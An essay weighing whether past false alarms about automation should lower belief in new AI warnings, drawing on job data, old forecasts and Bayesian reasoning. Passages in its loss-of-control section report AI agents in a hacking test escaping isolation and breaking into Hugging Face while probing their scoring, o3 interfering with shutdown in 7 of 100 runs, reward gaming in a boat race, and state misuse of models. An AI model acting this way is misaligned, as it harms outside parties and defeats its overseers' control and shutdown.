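Weak hiring and low unemployment can coexist because few new people are looking for work. Job growth averaged 71,000 a month in 2026, and only 47,000 over the last three months. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration near zero, even the lower figure is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. His reasoning follows the automation commission's 1966 rule, with a much smaller figure for labour force growth.

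For Amodei's forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least 6 percentage points by the middle of 2030, which means about 10 million more people out of work. About a third of his five-year period has passed, and the national figures show no sign that this rise has started.

Layoffs have not surged either. The investment bank Goldman Sachs thinks the wave is only delayed and expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That 3 percent is fewer than 40 people, and workers often don't know why their employer dismissed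 them. The poll also cannot count people who were never hired.

The evidence of an AI effect is strongest for that last group. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and compares employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. That is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, and this 19 percent is the study's headline gap.

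Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The losses are in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them. High interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom would not obviously produce that pattern, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

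They do not call this proof. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, mostly because of education, health care and public administration. Earlier versions of the study gave gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a different calculation that allowed for changes at each firm. By the present method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by 4 points over the next eleven months.

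If the gap kept widening at that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. That would be a severe loss for young office workers, though less than the half Amodei warned of. A straight-line projection is crude when the technology is improving quickly, and young workers in exposed occupations only roughly represent the entry-level jobs he meant.

The payroll study and Fairlie and Wu's survey can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or a hospital and count as employed. Fairlie and Wu's sample is also much smaller, so it could miss a modest effect. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022.

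The gap's starting date makes it hard to blame AI for all of it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, most of the gap opened before AI could do those jobs, though employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

The same doubt applies to office work as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work, that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, and companies had hired far more office staff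 than usual during the pandemic. The researchers name that hiring boom and interest rates as possible causes. Even if AI explained all 1.5 million missing jobs, they would equal less than 1 percent of the labour force.

### Call centres

Customer service is one of the jobs AI companies have targeted most directly. Altman said it would be "totally gone" but gave no date (Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009.

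Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Jobs in both grew together until ChatGPT appeared, after which call centre jobs stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing. A general slowdown would have hit both, so this is fairly good evidence that something specific to call centres changed, and chatbots are the most obvious explanation.

The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its call-centre workforce nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI makes labour easier to trade between countries because it makes language easier to trade. If she is right, AI could be moving some jobs from rich countries to the Philippines while removing others, which would fit Revelio's finding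 that the decline began in rich countries. In that case, Philippine growth could stop once chatbots improve. The head of the outsourcing company TaskUs said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

What is happening to call-centre workers is closer to what happened to the handloom weavers than to the mass unemployment that the Triple Revolution memo warned of. Among those in middle-income countries who change jobs, only about 11 percent move to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

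### What AI would be able to do

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years appears in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The book collects essays he had written a few years earlier, so the forecast dates from 1965 or perhaps 1960. The American Interest dates it to 1956, probably by confusing it with the better-known predictions, including one about chess, that he and Newell made in a speech in November 1957. On any of these dates, the twenty years were over by 1985.

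Simon predicted what machines would be technically capable of, and he expected people to stay employed in the work where the machines' advantage was smallest. People often mistakenly list him among those who warned about jobs. He was wrong about the technology, but employment has so far turned out as he expected.

In 1970, Life magazine quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said that the reporter had misquoted him. He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, though by less.

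Early forecasters saw programs solve a few simple problems and assumed that bigger machines would let them solve hard ones. Experience has since made people more cautious, and in the 2020s many forecasts turned out too cautious. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected the best AI to get about 13 percent right by June 2022, but it got 50 percent.

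Researchers in the field were not much better at predicting when AI would acquire particular skills. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, the median forecast was that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. Language models wrote passable essays by 2023, while driverless trucks are still rare. The researchers had the order right, but the gap is already longer than the one year they expected.

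*AI 2027*, the extinction scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is unusual because it dates the steps along the way. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best models would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. The best published score was about 75 percent that summer and about 81 percent by the end of the year. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and a co-author graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's speed. If that ratio had held from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the superhuman programmer it predicted for March 2027 would arrive in early 2028. That error would be much smaller than Simon's, but the 2027 date in the title would still be wrong.

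Amodei's forecast about code shows why the wording matters. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In October he said this was now true of many teams at Anthropic. But his forecast was about code in general, and most companies were well behind. He was about right for the people he knew best, and someone in his position could easily assume that everyone else was like them.

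### Loss of control and misuse

The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in May 1960, gave a fuller warning that experts still cite. Wiener started with a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play draughts and could soon beat Samuel. He reasoned that a machine may act too fast for people to understand what it is doing in time to intervene. People therefore had to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

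He set no date and no probability, so nobody can say whether the warning was early or late. But he described a mechanism that people can look for, and small examples of it have been common since the 2010s. In 2016, an OpenAI program trained to win a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race.

A much more serious example came in July 2026, during a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. It seems the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had given them a purpose, and they pursued it in a way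 nobody at the company intended, which is very close to what Wiener described.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so the skill and the inclination were part of the exercise, and because people regained control without a catastrophe. The incident is still hard to dismiss as just a laboratory result, because the victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part.

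OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new containment rules and a system for halting its models quickly. The pauses may have averted a harm, but nobody can show that, because nobody knows what the models would have done otherwise. They do show that the company took the danger seriously enough to stop work on its most valuable products.

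OpenAI was mocked for its caution in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's caution cannot explain why little harm followed, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the model in August.

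OpenAI's 2019 warning about misuse was a false alarm for GPT-2 but proved early for language models in general. In 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models for covert propaganda, though without reaching many people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. OpenAI had foreseen some of the misuse in 2019, but nobody there had mentioned this sort of attack, which was probably the most dangerous kind.

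The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and signed by Hinton, Altman and Amodei. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability, so only extinction could confirm it and nothing could refute it. It sets out a priority rather than a forecast, and people can only judge whether that priority was sensible.

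Some people who share the concern have given probabilities and timeframes. Hinton said in late 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, and Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10 percent within a decade. Neither period is close to ending.

### Failed dismissals

The people who said AI would never manage something have a poor record too.

| Claim | What happened | Time taken |
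|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will not be only a chess player | In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else | 18 years |
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: it may take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016 | 19 years |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists, 2004: it is hard to imagine rules for turning left through oncoming traffic | Google's test cars were driving on public roads in 2010 | 6 years |
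| Yann LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | ChatGPT could answer such questions | About a year |
| Forecasters with strong track records, 2022: a 2.3 percent chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025 | 3 years |

Levy and Murnane reasoned well from the programming of their time, in which people wrote out rules for the computer to follow. They did not foresee that engineers would train computers on examples instead. Many dismissals failed similarly, because critics were right that the current method could not do the job but assumed that no other method would come along.

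The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus does not belong on the list, although people often put him there. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. A program beat him two years later, but his claim was about the programs of 1965, and it was correct.

A list of failed dismissals, like one of expired prophecies of doom, contains only failures.

Sceptics have often been right about how fast AI would spread. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, and he has graded them every year since. He was largely right that self-driving cars and humanoid robots would spread more slowly than their makers promised.

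Dismissals of warnings about job losses have held up better than dismissals of what AI can do, but some are too sweeping. Huang has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". His claim is consistent with the national unemployment rate, but it is hard to reconcile with eight quarters of decline in call centres, and the payroll records of young workers provide little support for it.

Dismissals of the warning that people could lose control of AI are the hardest to grade. Samuel answered Wiener in Science in September 1960, writing that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and denying that it could have a will of its own. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that AI would have no drive to dominate or survive, because it had not evolved and people would have no reason to build one in.

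In 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether models would let people shut them down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and they also needed no wish for power. Machines can resist or evade their operators even if Samuel, LeCun and Zador are right that they have no will or survival instinct.

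## How much should past false alarms lower belief in a new warning?

Past false alarms are a reason to doubt a new warning of mass unemployment, but a weaker one than most people who cite them suppose. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, six failed automation scares roughly halve the chance that a seventh is right. They are much less relevant to the warning that people could lose control of AI, because those scares were about jobs.

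### Counting the scares

The simplest estimate uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. Each trial then shifts weight towards the rates that make its outcome more likely. If half of all automation scares came true, the chance of six failures in a row would be 1 in 64. If only one in twenty came true, it would be about 74 percent. After six failures, the weighted average of all the rates is (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 1/8.

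The answer depends on how people count.

| Scares counted | Number | Chance that the next comes true |
|---|---|---|
| The 1930s, the 1960s and the microchip | 3 | 1/5 |
| Also the Luddites, the 1990s and the robot worries of the 2010s | 6 | 1/8 |
| Also minor episodes such as the Swing riots, with separate entries for different countries | 12 | 1/14 |

The history doesn't settle which count is right. Even the count of six is debatable, because Frey and Osborne's estimate, the best-known warning of the 2010s, covers the period to about 2033. Without it, the count is five and the chance is 1/7.

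The starting assumption matters too. With no scares on record the rule gives 1/2, so a magistrate in Nottingham in 1811 would have had to put the chance of lasting mass unemployment at 50 percent. Someone who starts at one in ten is in the same position as a person who began with Laplace's assumption and then saw eight failures. Six more failures lower that estimate only from 10 percent to 1/16, or about 6 percent.

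Laplace's rule also requires independent trials, and automation scares are not independent. If new wants and the slow spread of machines kept people employed in the 1960s, they probably did so in the 1980s too, so the six scares may be closer to one long test than to six separate ones. That makes them weaker evidence. But if whatever protected jobs is still there, it will protect them again, and a person who knows this can be more confident that the new warning is false than 1/8 suggests. If AI removes that protection, the six failures give little reason to doubt the new warning.

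Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds of another were 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would put them far higher. Likewise, how much past false alarms about automation should lower belief in a new warning depends on why displaced workers found other jobs and whether that reason still holds.

### What a warning adds

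One can also treat a warning as evidence of danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new technologies, or 5 percent, are dangerous. People warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones, which is 45, and about 60 percent of the safe ones, which is 570. Of the 615 warnings, 45 are right, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 5 to about 7 percent. If people warned about only 10 percent of the safe technologies, there would be 95 false alarms and the same 45 correct warnings, so a warning would raise the chance to about 32 percent.

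How much a warning should change belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for the undiscriminating warners and 90/10, or 9, for the careful ones. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, so a ratio of 9 raises it to 9 to 19, or 32 percent.

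| Share of safe technologies that draw a warning | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if nobody warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 7 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 3 | 14 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | 32 percent | 0.6 percent |

In the top row, people warn about safe and dangerous technologies equally often, so a warning is no evidence either way and belief stays at 5 percent. A smoke alarm that rings at random is not evidence for or against a fire. It is therefore a mistake to reason from "these warners are always wrong" to "so it will be fine." At most, the warners' record justifies ignoring the warning.

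A warning could push belief below its starting point only if people warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. There is a weak case that this happens with jobs. Machines that made workers redundant on a large scale would probably raise output per hour very fast, but worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was slow. A scare when growth is slow may therefore be slight evidence that machines are not replacing workers on a large scale, though six scares are far too few to establish the pattern.

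The share of warnings that turn out to be false is a poor guide to whether warnings are worth hearing. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the chance of a tornado in a given place in any given hour is tiny, so a warning that raises it to one in four is very informative. A warning loses its value when people often issue it when nothing is wrong, and measuring how often they do so requires also counting the times when nothing was wrong and no one issued a warning.

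The record of automation scares gives some clue to which row describes the people who warn about jobs. If 7 percent of their warnings come true, the probability of six straight failures is about 63 percent. If 32 percent come true, it is about 10 percent. The record is therefore more than six times as likely if the warners are undiscriminating. Someone who began undecided between the two rows would have given the first warning about a 20 percent chance of being right, and would give the seventh about 11 percent. This is the halving mentioned at the start, and it overstates the evidence from the scares because it treats them as independent.

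Laplace's 1/8 is already the chance that a scare comes true, so it replaces the 7 or 32 percent, not the 5 percent. Starting from 1/8 and then lowering belief in a warning again because of the warners' bad record counts the same failures twice.

Two centuries without lasting mass unemployment from machines should also lower the 5 percent itself, and should lower it just as much even if nobody had ever issued a warning.

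### Confident warnings and cautious ones

A failed warning should lower its author's credibility more if the author was sure of it. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Some people feared that Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon if America gave Ukraine more powerful arms, and others mocked them each time a new weapon arrived and he did not. Suppose one theory puts the chance of a nuclear strike at 2 percent for each new weapon, another puts it at zero, and a person thinks both equally likely. After three weapons and no strike, belief in the 2 percent theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 percent, because that theory gave a 94 percent chance of no strike.

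His contrasting case is an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who insists at every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. If she puts the chance at 90 percent, and a listener who thinks it practically zero trusts her as much as he trusts himself, his estimate starts at 45 percent. After three ordinary Republican terms, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance if her theory was right, his estimate should fall to 0.09 percent.

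The same calculation works for automation. Suppose we start with equal odds on two theories, one that each wave of machines has a 50 percent chance of causing lasting mass unemployment and one that no wave ever will. After six waves without lasting mass unemployment, the probability of the first theory falls from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent. If the first theory instead gives each wave a 2 percent chance, its probability falls only to 47 percent. The record has nearly ruled out the Triple Revolution committee's view that the machines of its day were bound to destroy jobs, but it is only weak evidence against the view that every wave carries a small risk.

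Alexander also distinguishes dangers that stay constant from dangers that grow. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug, because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient trusts the doctor less each time. At 1,000 milligrams the patient dies. Penny Panic's danger stays constant, since nothing makes a coup more likely with each election. Alexander compares AI to the drug. He describes critics of a Californian safety bill who argued that people had worried about two smaller sizes of AI model and that both had proved harmless.

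The drug example assumes that some dose is deadly, and the history of jobs is a partial test of that assumption. Output per hour has multiplied many times over in two centuries, but unemployment has not trended upward with it. If the danger to jobs rose smoothly with automation, some sign of it should have appeared by now. There could still be a threshold, because displaced workers can keep finding other work until machines can do nearly all of it. Small symptoms of loss of control, however, have appeared. The most serious was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

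Alexander writes that a warning that something "will happen eventually" and might happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction. This is right about one such warning but too lenient about a long series of them. If someone warns every year for ten years that there is a 20 percent chance of disaster that year, and the figure is correct, all ten years will pass without one only about 11 percent of the time. Ten years without a disaster are therefore some reason to doubt the figure.

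### The coffee argument

The version of the historical argument that annoys Alexander most is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. He devoted a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to looking for a charitable reading. As it stands, he wrote, the argument is no better than saying that someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and therefore AI is a fish.

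Someone who cites a past false alarm may only mean to show that warnings can be wrong, but this refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. Or they may want to bring to mind a long list of other panics that came to nothing. Alexander points out that someone else can then bring up tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, which people worried about too little and too late. Using the list honestly would require showing that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could.

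Alexander argues that the coffee example is hardly evidence at all, even as one piece among many. He compares it to an argument about the war in Ukraine. Suppose a hundred factors matter in a war, and an advocate for Russia looks for a Russian advantage and finds that Russia has good tanks. A listener learns only that Russia has at least one advantage out of a hundred, which was never in doubt. The advocate would have found one whoever was going to win, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The tanks would be weak evidence if the advocate had picked one of the hundred factors at random, but the coffee example wasn't picked at random either.

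Alexander admits that his own side does the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander liked this story as a warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible, until he noticed that it was the coffee argument in reverse.

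Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is harder to dismiss, because it covers nearly every technological apocalypse the public has believed in since the First World War. His example of nuclear war also bears on the likelihood ratio. People feared first the blast, then fallout, then nuclear winter. When the soot from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 failed to rise as the models of nuclear winter implied, the models lost support, and Landau-Taylor expects a new one may yet replace them. A fear that outlives several sets of reasons probably doesn't depend much on any of them. If people want apocalypse stories, as he thinks, they will produce warnings about safe and dangerous technologies alike, as in the upper rows of the table.

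Past false alarms are a good reason to give little weight to how popular a fear is, but not much of a reason to discount the arguments for it. Landau-Taylor himself wants people to judge each argument on its merits.

### "The Doomers Were Right"

Alexander mentions another flaw in the coffee example in a footnote. Kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffeehouses, and people did. The blogger algon33 expands on this point in the essay *The Doomers Were Right*, which readers debated on the forum LessWrong. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. Algon33 also argues that television made people worse at reading difficult books. The people who gave these warnings foresaw real losses, but they missed the benefits, which algon33 thinks were larger, and exaggerated how far the changes would go.

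One commenter replied that picking out the warnings that came true is no better than picking out the ones that failed. Sceptics claim that people tend to overestimate the harm new things do, not that new things never do harm. The only way to test for overestimation is to collect cases without regard to their outcome. The commenter's own list of failures included a recent forecast of the Rapture, so it wasn't an unbiased sample either. Another reader defended the essay as a reply to the general mood that doomsayers are always wrong, which a few counterexamples are enough to refute.

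I think the most useful objection in the thread came from a third reader, who distinguished two kinds of doomsayer. Those who predict moral or social decline are often partly right, because decline comes in degrees and people in the past would have seen much of modern life as decline, whereas those who predict the end of the world are either right or wrong. All of algon33's examples are of the first kind, and people who fear extinction from AI are of the second.

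The base rate for a new warning about jobs also depends on whether it is about particular trades or work in general.

### Which past cases are comparable?

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University has done something close to what the LessWrong commenter asked for. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* of his book of the same name, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Mazur judged them a generation later, when scientists knew much more, and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Lawless drew up the list when the outcomes of many of the disputes were still unknown, so it should be fairly free of hindsight, though it leaves out warnings too obscure to cause a controversy.

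This is a very different base rate from zero in six. Mazur also found that true warnings usually differed from false ones from the start, though the amount of press hype made no difference. True warnings tended to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and warnings from such research were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. These are tendencies in 31 cases, and the most famous warning, Rachel Carson's about the pesticide DDT, had neither of these two features.

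By Mazur's criteria, the Triple Revolution memo looked doubtful in 1964 because campaigners wrote it during a wave of similar worries. AI warnings vary by these criteria. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction is a campaign document, although scientists signed it. Palisade's shutdown tests and the payroll study of young workers are ordinary research with much smaller claims. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed futurists' old predictions and likewise found that the relatively accurate ones came from people who knew the subject deeply and had learned from earlier mistakes.

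A much larger review points in the same direction but is weaker than it looks. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a study by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, of 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted, and later science must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger was not there. Only four cases passed:

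- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the long refusal to approve the irradiation of food
- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize, for fear that a blight would return

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still uncertain. In the rest, nobody had regulated, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or a remedy had created risks of its own.

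Hansen and Tickner's figures don't establish their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are those that critics had complained about, so four in 88 measures how often the critics were right, not how often warnings are false. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out scares that governments did not act on. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. If every uncertain case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty.

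The risk analyst Cox (2007) had already objected to how the cases were sorted in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), the journal article in which the count of four first appeared. He complained that they called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Such criteria could make even a non-existent danger look real. Acid rain is a milder example from the later study. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk because it harmed some high-altitude spruce and fir forests, although an American government assessment had found most forests unaffected. Much like algon33, they count a partly correct warning as fully correct.

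The swine flu case also shows that base rates can mislead. In early 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Experts noted that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and doctors vaccinated 40 million people before reports of a rare nerve disease among them stopped the programme. The epidemic never came. A record with no exceptions had misled the experts into expecting an epidemic, and the record of automation scares could mislead people into dismissing a real danger.

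None of these classes fits AI closely. Earlier automation scares are the closest match for warnings about job losses, because the claim and the mechanism are much the same. Warnings about loss of control have no good class. "Technology panics" is a poor one because it combines fears that experts shared with fears that they rejected. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop a new particle collider because he feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists were nearly unanimous that it would not. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about the risk of extinction, and some of the most eminent are worried.

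### Is thinking different from muscle?

People who warn about AI can reply that it is a different kind of case from earlier machines. Somebody has made the same claim in every scare. Norbert Wiener made it about machines that replaced judgment instead of muscle, and the Triple Revolution committee made it about cybernation. Since people claim a break with the past whether or not there is one, the claim alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Supporting it takes evidence that would be unlikely if AI were just another machine.

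The best candidate for a relevant difference between AI and earlier machines is the range of tasks it can do. Looms and tractors each did a narrow kind of work, so the people they displaced could move to other jobs. A single language model writes computer code, translates, drafts contracts and answers customers' questions, and its developers are trying to add more tasks. If such a system can also learn the new jobs that people invent as they grow richer, displaced workers will have nowhere to move. So far, these systems do computer work much better than manual work, as the scarcity of driverless trucks suggests.

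People who cite Wassily Leontief's fable of the horses seldom mention how well horses had survived earlier machines. Their numbers grew throughout the railway age, partly because horses had to haul the extra goods that trains brought to stations. A forecaster in 1900 who counted the steamboat, the railway and the factory steam engine as three false alarms would have estimated, using Laplace's rule, a 1/5 chance that the next machine would replace horses. The earlier machines had always left some work for horses, but the petrol engine replaced them because it could go wherever they could.

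Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade, and customers sometimes prefer to deal with a human. People also own things and vote, so someone whose labour had become worthless might still live on shares, a pension or public money. But ownership and votes affect whether people would have an income, not whether they would have jobs.

Someone unsure whether AI is more like the tractor or the petrol engine can assign a probability to each. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that AI is like earlier machines, so that the 1/8 estimate from the record applies, and a 30 percent chance that it can also do the new work, in which case the chance of mass unemployment is 50 percent. The overall chance of mass unemployment is then 0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 24 percent. Most of that comes from the second possibility, about which the six old scares provide no evidence. People who disagree about AI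 and jobs mostly disagree about how likely that possibility is, even when they seem to be arguing about past scares.

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes experts who rely on a rule that is nearly always right, such as that a noise in the night is only the wind. They have excellent records but add nothing to the rule, which fails on exactly the occasions when people need an expert. The rule "it is always just another scare" has the same problem. If ten economists dismiss AI unemployment because past scares proved false, they have supplied one piece of evidence, not ten. The same is true of people who warn about AI but took their fears from one another, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI company founders he inspired.

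### Forgotten warnings and missing witnesses

Nobody has a full list of past warnings, and existing lists are biased in several directions. People tend to remember a warning that came true as part of the disaster's history and forget that it was a forecast. A warning that people acted on may look like a hoax afterwards, as the year-2000 bug does to many. People have forgotten thousands of dull warnings about minor dangers, whether they were right or wrong, but they remember the absurd failures because those make good stories.

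Some of the bias is deliberate. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents in which companies planned to recruit respected scientists and politicians to cast doubt on the risks of their products. They suspect this is one reason so many real dangers had a reputation as false alarms.

Past false alarms count less against warnings of extinction than against other warnings, because nobody would survive to record an extinction warning that came true. In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford, called this the anthropic shadow and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

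In his 2024 paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued against the view that our survival is weak evidence about the risk of extinction because we could not have observed our own extinction. A much older thought experiment shows the difficulty with this view. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them all fire, and is unhurt. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to hit him.

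Suppose one theory gives each of six dangerous technologies a 50 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and another gives each a 1 percent chance. People had a 1.6 percent chance of surviving all six under the first theory and a 94 percent chance under the second, so their survival favours the second by about sixty to one. Survival counts as evidence even though no one could have observed extinction. I find this argument persuasive, but survival is only slight evidence against a 1 percent risk, and it cannot rule out a danger that has only just appeared.

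The anthropic shadow (we can't observe a past in which humanity died out) excuses fewer failed forecasts than people sometimes suppose. In 1950 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life over, the survivors of a catastrophe reduced to barbarism, or the world under a single government. People would have been alive to record either of the last two outcomes, and neither occurred, so the shadow can't excuse his failed forecast. It doesn't excuse failed forecasts of mass unemployment either, because people would survive that too.

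### Is our time special?

Another argument would lower belief in almost any dramatic forecast. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer takes the idea from cosmology that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe and applies it to time. He supposes that human history will last at least 300,000 years. A person who lives to 100 sees about 0.03 percent of that, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the most important period fell within that person's life. (He mistakenly wrote 0.33 percent, which makes his case look weaker than it is.) He adds that people naturally overrate the importance of their own time.

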